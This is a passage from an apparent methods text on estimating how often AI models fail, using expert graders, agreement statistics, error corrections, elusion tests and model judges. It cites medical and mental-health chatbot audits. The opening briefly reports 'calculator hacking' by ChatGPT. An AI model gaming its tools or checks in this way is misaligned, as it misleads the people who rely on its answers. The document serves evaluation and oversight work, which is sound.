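When failures are rare, experts must review many randomly sampled conversations to find one. Williams and colleagues found calculator hacking in ChatGPT at a rate of 35.2 per 100,000. At that rate, a random sample of 2,000 would contain no cases about half the time.

If experts find no failures, the ordinary formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the company were certain that its model never fails. It can find a sensible upper limit by asking how high the failure rate could be before a clean sample became very unlikely. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent transcripts are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

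(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If experts find no failures in 2,000 transcripts, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.15%, or 1 in 670, by the *rule of three*.

In their safety study, Agweyu and colleagues sampled each age group in proportion to its share of the patients, so only 14 of the 1,469 were aged 60 or over. Experts found no harmful advice in those 14 visits, and the study's table gives a confidence interval of 0% to 0%. This must be a mistake, because the same table gives 77% to 100% for a finding that applied to all 14 patients, so the interval for a finding that applied to none of them should be 0% to 23%. The rule of three would have given an upper bound of 21%. Harmful advice could have been quite common for older patients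 without showing up in so small a group.

The cost rises quickly as the bound gets tighter. If an expert needs ten minutes for each transcript (an assumption, and an optimistic one for long medical or legal conversations), the bill looks like this:

| To show that the rate is below | Clean transcripts needed | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 50 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 5,000 |

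Five thousand hours is nearly three years of full-time work for one person, and costs $500,000 at $100 an hour. The bound holds only if the experts find no failures in the 30,000 transcripts. If they find one, the company needs about 47,000 transcripts to support the same bound. At such low rates, a handful of mistaken verdicts could outnumber the real failures. One way to reduce the cost is to have a model review the transcripts first and experts check its work.

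Measuring harm to people is harder still because serious harm is rare. In the randomised trial, 31 of 9,347 patients died or were hospitalised. According to Agweyu and colleagues, detecting a modest difference in these outcomes would have taken more than 100,000 patients.

### What experts found in Nairobi

Korom and colleagues drew a random sample of 5,666 visits and had 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, grade the clinical notes. The physicians did not know that the study involved an AI tool or which clinicians had used it. They rated the patient history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error.

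Clinicians with the tool made 13% fewer treatment errors and 16% fewer diagnostic errors. The published figures imply that physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% of visits with it. UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*, a commentary from the University of California, San Francisco, suggests that these very high rates and a non-standard way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the reductions. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, paid for the study, chose the physicians and took part in the analysis.

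Penda's staff can file a safety report when a patient is harmed or nearly harmed, and they filed 12 during the study. Most of the errors the physicians marked probably did no obvious harm, so under-reporting can't explain the whole gap between the number of reports and the number of errors. But someone with only the safety reports would not have guessed that independent physicians would object to the treatment in about half of all visits.

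These physicians graded the clinicians' care, so the study gives no failure rate for the AI's advice. Agweyu and colleagues' safety study of the earlier version does give one. They sampled visits from July to September 2024 in which a clinician had asked the tool for its fullest form of advice, and a panel of Kenyan doctors judged 7.8% of the responses potentially harmful (95% interval 6.5% to 9.3%). The panel considered the safety concern major in 2.5% and minor in the rest. Clinicians used the tool in only 47% of consultations and may have turned to it for harder cases, so the rate might have been different if the tool had run on every visit.

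The 7.8% can't be combined with the clinicians' own feedback to calculate a reporting fraction. In the 2025 study, clinicians gave a thumbs-down to 1,069 of 155,450 responses, or 0.7%, but they were rating a newer version of the tool, and nobody matched their ratings with expert verdicts on the same responses.

Penda had also done its own small audit soon after it introduced the tool in early 2024. Its quality team drew 100 random cases, was able to score 99, and found no unsafe advice. By the rule of three, that result was compatible with a rate of up to 3%. If 7.8% of the responses had been harmful by the team's standard, the chance of 99 clean ones would have been about 1 in 3,000, so chance is a poor explanation. The tool or the way clinicians used it may have changed in the months between, but the two groups of graders probably also had different ideas of what counts as harmful. If the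 in-house team would have objected only to the major concerns, the chance of finding none rises to about 8%. A single evaluator had contributed 10 of the 37 major cases, and when the researchers reviewed them, many turned out to be judgement calls.

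## How far an expert's verdict can be trusted

Penda's own team and the outside panel in Nairobi were both qualified to judge medical advice, yet they reached very different results. Besides checking its experts' qualifications, a company therefore needs to know how large their errors are and in which direction they go. Their verdicts are then still useful, like readings from a thermometer known to read slightly high.

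A grader can miss a real failure or mark a sound response as a failure. *Sensitivity* is the share of real failures the grader marks as failures, and *specificity* is the share of sound responses the grader passes.

### A protocol for grading

The company should first write down what counts as a failure. Suppose a user asks how much notice a landlord must give but doesn't mention a country, and the model gives an answer that is right only in England. If the standard doesn't cover such cases, experts will judge them differently.

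Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, tested a detailed standard for conversations with users who may be suicidal. Clinicians filled in a form with 30 items, each with its own definition, and their answers determined a grade for each of five aspects of the conversation, such as whether the chatbot guided the user to human care. The main grades were best practice, suboptimal with low potential for harm, and high potential for harm. The most severe problem decided the grade, so a chatbot that left out a crisis line the user needed got the worst grade for guidance, even if it was warm and helpful.

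The experts should see neither the user flags nor the name of the model, since someone who expects a new version to be better may grade it more leniently. Two experts should grade each transcript independently, and a third should settle any disagreements. The company should keep the original verdicts, because it can't calculate how often the two experts agreed from the final ones.

Graders can also drift apart over time. Bentley and colleagues had three clinicians rate each of 90 simulated conversations, and checked agreement after every 30. Agreement fell from 0.81 to 0.77, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The clinicians received feedback at each check, so the study doesn't show how far they would have drifted without it.

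Finally, the company should mix in *seeded transcripts*, whose correct verdicts it already knows. Some contain a planted error, such as a dose ten times too high, and others are conversations that several experts have checked and found sound. The graders don't know which transcripts are seeded. The share of planted errors they catch estimates their sensitivity, and the share of sound conversations they pass estimates their specificity. The company leaves the seeded transcripts out when it calculates the failure rate.

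### Why 94% agreement can be poor

In this invented example, two experts grade the same 2,000 transcripts and each finds 100 failures:

| | Second expert: failure | Second expert: no failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert: failure | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| First expert: no failure | 60 | 1,840 | 1,900 |
| Total | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

The two experts agree on 1,880 transcripts, or 94%. But when one marks a failure, the other agrees only 40% of the time. Most of the 94% comes from transcripts that both experts passed, and two people who each marked a random 5% of transcripts as failures would also both pass most transcripts.

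Cohen's kappa, which Potts and Sudhof used to compare their model annotators, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two people marking 5% at random would both mark 0.05 × 0.05 of the transcripts and both pass 0.95 × 0.95, so they would agree on 90.5%. That gives

κ = (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.37

If each expert had marked half of the transcripts as failures, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 94% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.88.

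Kappa depends on how common failures are as well as on how good the graders are. Two graders with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity, whose mistakes are independent, would have a kappa of 0.63 if half of all responses failed and 0.52 if 5% did. A company should be careful about comparing kappas from audits with very different failure rates. Kappa also can't reveal mistakes that graders share, for example because they learned the same outdated guideline, which is why the seeded transcripts are worth including.

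### How well clinicians agree in practice

In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 ChatGPT responses to difficult conversations about severe mental illness, suicide and emotional reliance on AI. They agreed on whether a response was desirable 71–77% of the time, a level of agreement OpenAI calls fair.

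These percentages are raw agreement. OpenAI doesn't report kappa, and we can't calculate it without knowing what share of responses the clinicians judged undesirable. If each clinician judged half of them undesirable, kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If each judged a fifth undesirable, it would be between 0.09 and 0.28, and the low end of that range is not much better than chance.

The clinicians in Bentley and colleagues' study did better, with an overall agreement of 0.77 by Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that can handle more than two graders. All three clinicians gave the same grade in about 75% of cases. But in more than a quarter of the disagreements between two clinicians, one chose best practice and the other high potential for harm. The form may explain some of these extreme disagreements, because overlooking one serious item can move a grade from one end of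 the scale to the other. An adjudicator could settle such a case by rereading the conversation.

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, found much weaker agreement. Three psychiatrists who had trained together for 90 minutes rated 360 responses from four models on eight qualities, such as empathy and potential for harm, without knowing which model wrote each response. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the responses. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and they regard anything below 0.40 as poor.

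The lowest value was for how clearly a response stated the limits of an AI. One psychiatrist scored 92% of the responses 2 out of 5 and explained in an interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI. Another thought a response only needed to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. The two psychiatrists were consistently applying different but sensible rules.

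The psychiatrists also disagreed most on some of the most dangerous subjects, including suicide, self-harm and hallucinations, but the difference was modest. On the five-point scale, ratings of responses about suicidal thoughts varied by about a seventh of a point more than those about ADHD.

The two studies aren't directly comparable. Bentley's clinicians judged whole conversations using a form with specific criteria, and they all worked for Spring Health, the company behind the evaluation, so they may have shared habits of judging. Jafari's psychiatrists scored broad qualities of single replies from 1 to 5. If most of those replies were about equally good, the intraclass correlation would be low even with small disagreements, for the same reason that kappa is low when failures are rare. Still, part of the difference in agreement probably comes from the forms, because specific questions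 leave raters less room to apply their own standards.

Experts can also disagree a lot even when their reported agreement is high. In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025), three physicians rated each of 4,249 possible medical actions on a nine-point scale, without seeing each other's ratings. The paper reports 95.5% concordance on appropriate and inappropriate actions, but ratings counted as concordant if they were within two points of each other. Physicians who chose 7, 8 and 9 were therefore concordant, even though a 7 means that leaving out the action would do mild harm and a 9 means severe harm.

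Training doesn't eliminate disagreement between experts. The physicians who graded the Nairobi visits for Korom and colleagues had model examples, task-specific training and regular office hours, and their agreement was still "fair but not excellent".

### Correcting for the graders' mistakes

A company that knows its graders' sensitivity and specificity can correct the failure rate they report. The graders mark some of the real failures, and they also mark some sound responses by mistake:

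observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

observed rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and therefore

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives it for model judges, but the algebra is the same for human experts.

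Suppose 5% of responses are failures, and the experts have 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity. Out of 100,000 responses they mark 4,000 of the 5,000 failures, plus 1,900 of the 95,000 sound ones. The observed rate is 5.9%, and the formula turns it back into 5%:

(0.059 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.039 / 0.78 = 5%

The observed rate was fairly close to the true rate because the sound responses wrongly marked as failures partly offset the real failures that were missed. The list of failures is much less accurate than the rate, since about a third of the marked responses are sound and 1,000 real failures are missing.

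The same correction would lower the estimate for the invented month from earlier, where experts found failures in 5% of the transcripts and we assumed their verdicts were correct. If those experts had these error rates, the true rate would be about 3.8%, or 38,000 failures in the month instead of 50,000.

The denominator is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one who flags good and bad responses at the same rate. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small, and the margin of error can grow sharply.

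If graders make mistakes at the same rate for two models, they make the difference between the models look smaller:

observed difference = true difference × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

OpenAI's clinicians found 39–52% fewer undesired responses from its new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o. If they made mistakes at the same rate for both models, the true reduction on those conversations was at least that large. OpenAI doesn't say whether the clinicians knew which model wrote each response. If they knew, they may have been more lenient with one model.

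### Where the error rates come from

Sensitivity and specificity are estimates, so the corrected failure rate has to include their uncertainty. Suppose experts mark 5.9% of 2,000 transcripts as failures, and the company estimated the experts' error rates from 200 seeded failures and 500 seeded sound conversations. The corrected rate is 5%, plus or minus about 2 percentage points, compared with 1 point if the experts never made mistakes. Much of the extra uncertainty comes from specificity, because most conversations are sound and a small change in the false-alarm rate affects every sound one.

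*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) accounts for this uncertainty by simulation. The researchers used a classifier to judge whether pairs of reviewers' comments were similar. It was right on 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 different ones. They redrew both error rates and the sample of papers 10,000 times, correcting the result each time. The classifier's three mistakes on the 94 different pairs are compatible with a false-alarm rate anywhere from about 1% to 9%, a range that would be far too wide for an audit of a model that fails 5% of the time.

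The error rates also have to apply to the transcripts in the audit. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, which would lead the company to overestimate its experts' sensitivity. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends measuring error rates on a subsample drawn by the same random method as the main sample and weighted the same way. For an expert audit, that could mean giving a random part of the sample to a second panel with more time and better reference material. At a 5% failure rate, 400 such transcripts would contain only about 20 failures, so the company would still need planted errors to estimate sensitivity with any precision.

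### Rare failures need a second look

Correcting the observed failure rate for expert error works badly when failures are rare. Suppose one response in 1,000 is a failure, and the experts have 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Out of 100,000 responses, they flag as failures 80 of the 100 real failures and 999 of the 99,900 sound responses. The observed rate is about 1.1%, eleven times too high, and 93% of the flagged responses are sound. Two such experts with independent mistakes would agree on 98% of the responses, but their kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, would be only 0.06.

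The formula still gives the right answer if the company knows the specificity exactly. If it believes specificity is 99.1%, the corrected rate is 0.23%, more than twice the true rate, and at 98.9% the corrected rate is negative. Estimating specificity with a standard error of even 0.1 percentage points would take about 10,000 sound transcripts. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which used a model to find mentions of pregnancy in police reports of car crashes, calls the corrected count meaningless at a prevalence near one in a thousand unless specificity is almost perfect. It therefore applied the correction only to records that a first search had picked out, 78% of which were real cases.

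OpenAI makes a similar point about its own detection system. It estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A system that wrongly flagged 0.1% of all users would flag more people than that through false alarms alone.

Adjudication is a better remedy for rare failures. A second expert can re-examine the 1,079 marked responses without reading the other 98,921. If the second expert has the same error rates as the first and their mistakes are independent, 64 real failures and about 10 false alarms will remain. The estimated rate is then 0.074%, which is somewhat too low but far closer to the true rate than 1.1%. In practice, a response that misled the first expert is more likely to mislead the second, so the adjudicator should look up the citation or run the code instead of rereading the answer.

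Because judgments of severe harm are noisy, Wu and colleagues counted an action as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe, and otherwise lowered it by one grade. Under this rule, a single lenient physician can keep a real danger out of the severe count. A company could use such a rule for its published rate and still investigate every case that any one expert rated severe.

Adjudicating only the marked responses cannot recover failures that the first expert missed. Missed failures also raise the upper bound given by the rule of three. For 2,000 clean transcripts, that bound is 0.15% if graders are perfect, about 0.19% if their sensitivity is 80%, and 0.75% if it is 20%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model judge that flagged no defects in one set of conversations, and concludes that such a zero cannot bound the true rate without independent human data. The company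 also has to measure sensitivity in the same unit as the failure rate, because an expert who catches 80% of bad conversations may catch far fewer of the bad replies in them.

### What a transcript leaves out

Even a perfect grader can only judge what is in the record. An expert can run a short script, but code written for a user's own database may fail only on that database. The record also rarely shows why the user wanted the answer or what they did with it.

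One of Jafari's psychiatrists said the same response could be perfect for one patient and harmful for another. Raters have to imagine the patient, the psychiatrist explained, and "I might imagine a different person than you do." Another said a reassuring reply might feel supportive but delay treatment for years. Higher expert ratings also don't guarantee better patient outcomes. In Nairobi, physicians found fewer errors in the notes of clinicians who used the AI tool, but Korom and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in how patients said they were doing.

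Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026), in *MonitrLLM*, collected some of this missing information from users. For two weeks, college students used a browser extension to submit ChatGPT conversations along with their purpose, a note on how it had gone and a satisfaction rating from 1 to 5. Two of the researchers independently coded 194 conversations and then discussed their disagreements until they agreed. They found failures in 45, a rate the paper gives as 23.1%:

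| | Conversations | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| No failure | 149 | 4.54 |
| Any failure | 45 | 3.02 |
| The model misunderstood the request | 15 | 2.80 |
| Factual error or hallucination | 7 | 3.57 |

In one case a student sent 16 follow-up messages and gave a rating of 4. The conversation looked productive, and a reader could learn only from the student's note that about 10% of what the model said was inaccurate. The students minded factual errors less than being misunderstood, possibly because they noticed only some of the errors, but seven conversations are too few to be sure.

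Ojewale and colleagues say that most of the failures could be recognized only with the user's note. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, because nobody graded the transcripts without the notes. The coders read the note first and counted a failure only if the note or rating suggested that the student's goal had not been met. This rule also explains part of the gap in ratings, since a low rating could be the reason for coding a failure.

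The rule also excludes errors the student didn't notice, so the 23.1% leaves out the failures that an expert audit is best placed to find. The students chose which conversations to submit, so the figure isn't a rate for all their conversations either.

### When experts reject a user's flag

Another student found that the model had given section numbers from an older edition of a text. An expert who graded the transcript without knowing which edition the student was using would have thought the numbers were correct. If the student had pressed thumbs-down, the audit would then have recorded a false alarm, although the student was right.

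A rejected flag can therefore mean either that the user was wrong or that the expert couldn't see the failure. In the invented month, experts rejected 8 of the 20 flagged transcripts in their sample. If three of those were real failures, flag precision would be 75% instead of 60%.

After the experts have recorded their verdicts, the company can look into this by showing them the flag and any comment, or by asking the user what went wrong. It should record any second verdict separately, not simply replace the first. Unflagged transcripts have no comment to prompt another look, so replacing verdicts would add failures only among the flagged ones, and users would appear to report a larger share of failures than they do. Experts should also be able to answer "cannot tell", so the company knows how many verdicts would have depended on a guess about the user.

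### Experts as the reference standard

Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication can fix disagreements like the one over AI disclaimers. Their psychiatrists understood the form but held different views of good care, so they could agree only if one of them gave up a defensible position. Long discussions might also lead the psychiatrists to conform without making them more accurate. The researchers still consider expert evaluation essential, and recommend publishing agreement figures and saying which professional views went into the grades.

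The objection is weaker for matters of fact. If two lawyers disagree about whether a court case exists, they can look it up. Experts can be wrong about facts too, but someone can show them the mistake. For factual errors, experts who have time to check their answers are a reasonable reference standard.

The disclaimer question has no known correct answer to check the experts' scores against, and averaging those scores can hide disagreement. If a score of 2 or less counted as a failure, the strict psychiatrist's scores would give a failure rate of at least 92%, while the lenient psychiatrist's, which were all 3, 4 or 5, would give a rate of zero. On 163 responses, the strict psychiatrist gave a 2 and the lenient one gave a 4. Their average is 3, so all 163 would pass even though the strict psychiatrist thought each was inadequate.

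The company has to choose a rule and put it in the written standard. For example, Bentley and colleagues' form classes a missing reminder that the user is talking to an AI as suboptimal, with low potential for harm. Clinicians can apply that rule consistently even if they would have chosen a different one, and readers of the failure rate can see what counts as a failure.

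## Using a model to read first and experts to correct it

A company that has written down its standard can also give it to a model judge, which can read every transcript each month. At ten minutes per transcript, experts would need about 167,000 hours to read a month of 1,000,000 conversations, or roughly a hundred years of full-time work for one person. *EuroExec* (2026), which compared models with experts on executives' decisions, argues that human evaluation is the best way to assess open-ended answers, but notes that organisations gradually lose access to the experts they used and so can't easily repeat the test on newer models.

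The judge can screen the transcripts to pick out the ones experts should read, or it can estimate the failure rate for all traffic, which experts then correct from a small sample. Screening is a good way to find failures, but on its own it gives the wrong failure rate.

### What a screener leaves behind

In this invented month, a judge reads all 1,000,000 transcripts and marks 70,000 (7%) as failures. Experts, whose verdicts we assume are correct, would confirm 40,000 of those (4% of all transcripts). The judge also passes 10,000 transcripts (1%) that are failures.

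| | Failure | No failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge marked it | 40,000 | 30,000 | 70,000 |
| Judge passed it | 10,000 | 920,000 | 930,000 |
| Total | 50,000 | 950,000 | 1,000,000 |

Reading only the marked transcripts would be an efficient use of the experts' time, because 57% of them would be failures, compared with 5% of a random sample. But the experts would miss a fifth of all failures, and so report a failure rate of 4% rather than 5%. They couldn't detect this error from the marked transcripts alone, because a judge that caught only 40,000 of 400,000 failures could have marked the same transcripts.

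The remedy is to have experts also read a random sample of the unmarked conversations. Lawyers call this an *elusion test*. In a large lawsuit, one side may have to hand over every relevant document out of millions, and software picks out the likely ones. According to ACEDS's *There is no one size fits all sample size appropriate for TAR*, the test sample comes from all the documents that nobody plans to hand over or read. (ACEDS is a professional association for this kind of work, and TAR stands for technology-assisted review.) The share of relevant documents in the sample estimates the *elusion rate*, which is the share among all the documents it was drawn from.

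In the invented month, the elusion rate is 10,000 out of 930,000, or only about 1.1%, but the pile is so large that it contains a fifth of all failures. An elusion rate therefore means little until the company multiplies it by the size of the pile and compares the result with the failures it has found. If only 1% of all transcripts were failures, a judge that marked nothing would miss every failure and still have an elusion rate of 1%, slightly lower than the rate in the example.

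Even a fairly large elusion test gives only a rough estimate. A sample of 1,000 unmarked transcripts would contain about 11 failures, so the company would estimate that the judge missed 10,000 failures, plus or minus 6,000. The judge's sensitivity could be anywhere from 71% to 91%.

*Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes a fixation among lawyers on samples of 2,399 documents, which are large enough for a margin of error of 2 percentage points when the rate is near 50%. At an elusion rate of 1.1%, the same sample size gives a margin of about 0.4 points, or 3,800 failures in the pile of 930,000 transcripts. A 2-point margin would be 18,600 transcripts, nearly twice the number of failures in the pile. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) sensibly suggests that people who quote such margins should state the size of their random sample instead.

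Experts should sample the marked pile too. ACEDS's *The elusion illusion and the AI revolution* warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate sensitivity, which lawyers call recall. For example, a company that assumed all 70,000 marked transcripts were failures would calculate a sensitivity of 70,000 / 80,000, or 87.5%, when the true figure is 80%.

The company should shuffle the two samples together so that experts don't know which transcripts the judge marked. *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) explains that an estimate of recall is meaningful only if the people assessing the documents are independent of the process under test. In litigation, lawyers often use the same review decisions to train the software, decide when to stop reviewing and validate the result. A company would make the same mistake if it adjusted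 its judge's instructions to fit a set of expert verdicts and then used those verdicts to measure the judge's sensitivity.

### Twenty thousand conversations with a mental-health chatbot

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) combined a screener with random sampling to study real conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. They looked for one kind of failure, in which a user showed signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury but received no crisis resources, such as the US crisis line number. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, and the company partly funds the research of a fifth.

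Ash has two layers of protection. The chatbot should detect the risk and direct the user to help. A separate classifier screens what users type, first with a fast model designed to miss very little and then with a slower language model that removes false alarms. If the classifier confirms a risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources.

The researchers drew 20,000 conversations at random from users who had agreed to share their data for research. A model judge read each conversation four times, looking for signs of risk. If the judge found signs of risk and the classifier had not, two psychologists read the conversation, and a third settled disagreements.

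| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Readings (of four) in which the judge had to see a risk | at least 1 | at least 3 |
| Conversations the judge marked | 576 | 224 |
| Of these, the classifier had caught | 300 | 156 |
| Left for psychologists to read | 276 | 68 |
| Psychologists confirmed a risk | 45 | 35 |
| User received no crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

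The researchers tightened the threshold in December because September's had produced more false alarms than the psychologists could keep up with. The stricter threshold probably missed few additional failures, since none of the 318 conversations that the judge had marked in only one or two readings in September turned out to be a failure.

All three failures involved self-injury. In one, the user wrote an ambiguous "SH" at the end of the conversation. In another, Ash got the user to promise to contact another person but gave no crisis line until two conversations later. In the third, Ash calmed the user down without offering resources, and the user left positive feedback saying the urge to self-harm had gone away. This was a failure by the study's standard, but the company would have received it as praise.

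Stamatis and colleagues divide the three failures by the 800 conversations the judge marked and report a rate of 0.38%. That denominator includes at least 264 false alarms. But their methods section defines the main measure as the share of confirmed-risk conversations in which the user received no resources. By that definition, the rate is 3.75% among the 80 confirmed conversations that the classifier had missed. Psychologists did not read the 456 conversations that the classifier had caught, but even if all of them were real cases, the rate would still be 3 out of 536, or 0.6%.

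None of these rates covers the conversations that the judge did not flag. The researchers therefore drew 600 conversations at random from the 20,000, and clinicians graded them without seeing the judge's or the classifier's results. The clinicians found signs of risk in six, and Ash had given crisis resources in all six. At the December threshold, the judge had flagged those six and five others in which the clinicians found no risk. Its specificity was 99.2% and its sensitivity was 100%, but with only six cases, the 95% interval for sensitivity runs from 54% to 100%.

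With no failures in 600 conversations, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/600, or 0.5% of all conversations. But only about 1% of conversations contained a risk, so a failure rate of 0.5% would mean that Ash failed about half of the users who needed help. Ash succeeded in all six of the conversations that contained a risk, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 39% in such conversations.

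Stamatis and colleagues also estimate that the 20,000 conversations contained between 3 and 5.5 failures, by dividing the three they found by the judge's sensitivity (100%, or 54% at the low end). This range is too narrow, because a count of three could plausibly have come from a process that produces one failure or eight on average. The calculation also assumes that the judge detects risk as reliably in the conversations Ash mishandled as in the others, but a hint too subtle for Ash may also be too subtle for the judge.

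The researchers say they do not estimate the rate of missed risk among all conversations, or among users who did not agree to share their data. They also do not estimate failures that both automatic systems and both clinicians missed. They add that a sample of 600 can detect only reasonably common failures. They also say their method would need new instructions and clinical checks before anyone used it for other dangers, such as delusions or eating disorders.

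The study doesn't establish how often Ash fails people at risk, but clinicians did grade a random sample of real conversations without seeing the automatic verdicts. A larger sample of the same kind would have narrowed the bound. To show that Ash fails fewer than 5% of users at risk, clinicians would need to grade about 60 conversations with such users and find no failures. If 1% of conversations involve a user at risk, they would have to read about 6,000 to find those 60.

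### Correcting the judge's estimate

When failures are less rare, a company can get more out of the judge by using its verdicts on all the transcripts, including the ones no expert reads. In *prediction-powered inference*, experts grade a random sample, and the company uses the differences between their verdicts and the judge's to correct the judge's overall rate:

estimated failure rate = judge's rate over all transcripts + average of (expert verdict − judge verdict) in the sample

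A verdict is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose experts grade 2,000 random transcripts from the invented month. A typical sample contains 60 transcripts that only the judge marked as failures and 20 that only the experts did, so the experts' verdict minus the judge's averages (20 − 60) / 2,000, or −2 percentage points. Adding that to the judge's rate of 7% gives an estimate of 5%, which is the true rate.

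The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, provided that the experts' sample is random and their verdicts are right. Its precision, however, does depend on the judge. The difference is −1 for 3% of transcripts, +1 for 1% and 0 for the rest, so

variance of the difference = 0.03 + 0.01 − 0.02² = 0.0396

standard error = √(0.0396 / 2,000) ≈ 0.45 percentage points

The judge's own rate adds almost no uncertainty because the judge read all one million transcripts. But the experts' verdicts alone would have given a standard error of 0.49 points, so adding the judge barely reduced the standard error.

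The formula gives the judge too much weight. Suppose that by chance the judge had marked 8% of the transcripts in the sample, compared with 7% of all transcripts. The sample would then contain too many failures, say 5.6%. The formula subtracts the whole extra point and gives 4.6%, which is too low because an extra point of marked transcripts adds only about 0.56 points of failures (about 57% of marked transcripts are failures, compared with 1% of unmarked ones).

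A better version multiplies the correction by a weight, written λ (lambda):

estimated failure rate = experts' rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate over all transcripts − judge's rate in the sample)

With λ = 1 this is the original formula, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. Chen and colleagues derive the weight that gives the smallest standard error. When the judge has read far more transcripts than the experts, that weight is the failure rate among marked transcripts minus the rate among unmarked ones, here 0.56. Using it, the estimate from the unlucky sample is 5.6% − 0.56%, or about 5.0%, and the standard error falls to 0.37 points.

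The company can improve the estimate further by using the judge to choose which transcripts experts read. The marked and unmarked transcripts make good strata because 80% of the failures are in the smaller group. The best split of 2,000 expert verdicts is about 530 on marked transcripts and 1,470 on unmarked ones, weighted to account for their sampling rates.

| Method, with 2,000 expert verdicts | Standard error (percentage points) | Equivalent number of random expert verdicts |
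|---|---|---|
| Experts only | 0.49 | 2,000 |
| Judge corrected by experts, λ = 1 | 0.45 | 2,400 |
| Judge corrected by experts, λ = 0.56 | 0.37 | 3,500 |
| Separate samples of marked and unmarked transcripts | 0.29 | 5,600 |

### Why the judge saves less work than expected

With a random sample and the best weight, each expert verdict counts for as much as 1 / (1 − r²) expert verdicts used without the judge, where r is the correlation between the expert's verdicts and the judge's. In the example, r is 0.66, so each verdict counts for as much as about 1.76.

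Raw agreement is as misleading here as it was with two experts. The judge in the example agrees with the experts on 96% of transcripts, but a judge that passed every transcript would agree on 95% and save the experts no work. If a judge marked a random 7% of transcripts as failures, giving its verdicts full weight would raise the standard error to 0.75 points, which is worse than ignoring it. For each expert verdict to be as informative as ten without the judge, the judge could disagree with the experts on only about 0.5% of transcripts.

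Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate at its task than the model it grades, no method of correcting it from a random sample can reduce the number of expert verdicts needed by more than half. This limit matters for companies auditing their best model. In tests on exam questions and chat answers, they rarely saw larger savings, and only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

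The gain can disappear when the judge is weak. Chen and colleagues tested several methods on real votes from a website where people compare two models' answers. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, predicted the votes, and the researchers corrected the predictions using a random tenth of the real votes, about 40 to 50 per comparison. Across 1,000 random splits, the uncorrected 90% intervals never contained the true result in three of the six combinations of judge and models. The weighted correction contained it about 90% of the time, with intervals 27 to 30 percentage points wide. But the ordinary formula applied to the same 40 to 50 human votes alone gives intervals about 24 to 26 points wide, so these judges saved no human work.

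Model judges may do better where there are facts to check than when judging which of two answers people prefer, which is partly a matter of taste. In *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025), prediction-powered inference ranked models fairly well on two difficult exams, using correct labels for only 5% of the questions (correlations of 0.77 and 0.79 with the true ranking).

A company may also want to combine verdicts on different units, for example if experts grade single replies but the company reports failures per conversation. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) solves a similar problem for search engines, where people label single documents but the score is for the whole query.

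### Last month's correction

A correction measured in one month can be wrong the next if the failure rate changes, even if the judge's sensitivity and specificity don't. Suppose the failure rate in the example doubles to 10% the next month, while the judge's sensitivity stays at 80% and its specificity at 96.8%. The judge now marks 10.8% of transcripts. Subtracting the old 2 points gives 8.8%, which is too low because the judge now has more failures to miss and fewer sound transcripts to mark by mistake.

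The sensitivity-specificity correction gives the correct answer, 10%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) prefer it for this reason in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, although it is less precise than prediction-powered inference when there are fresh expert verdicts. The correction works on new data only if the judge's mistakes depend only on whether the answer is really a failure.

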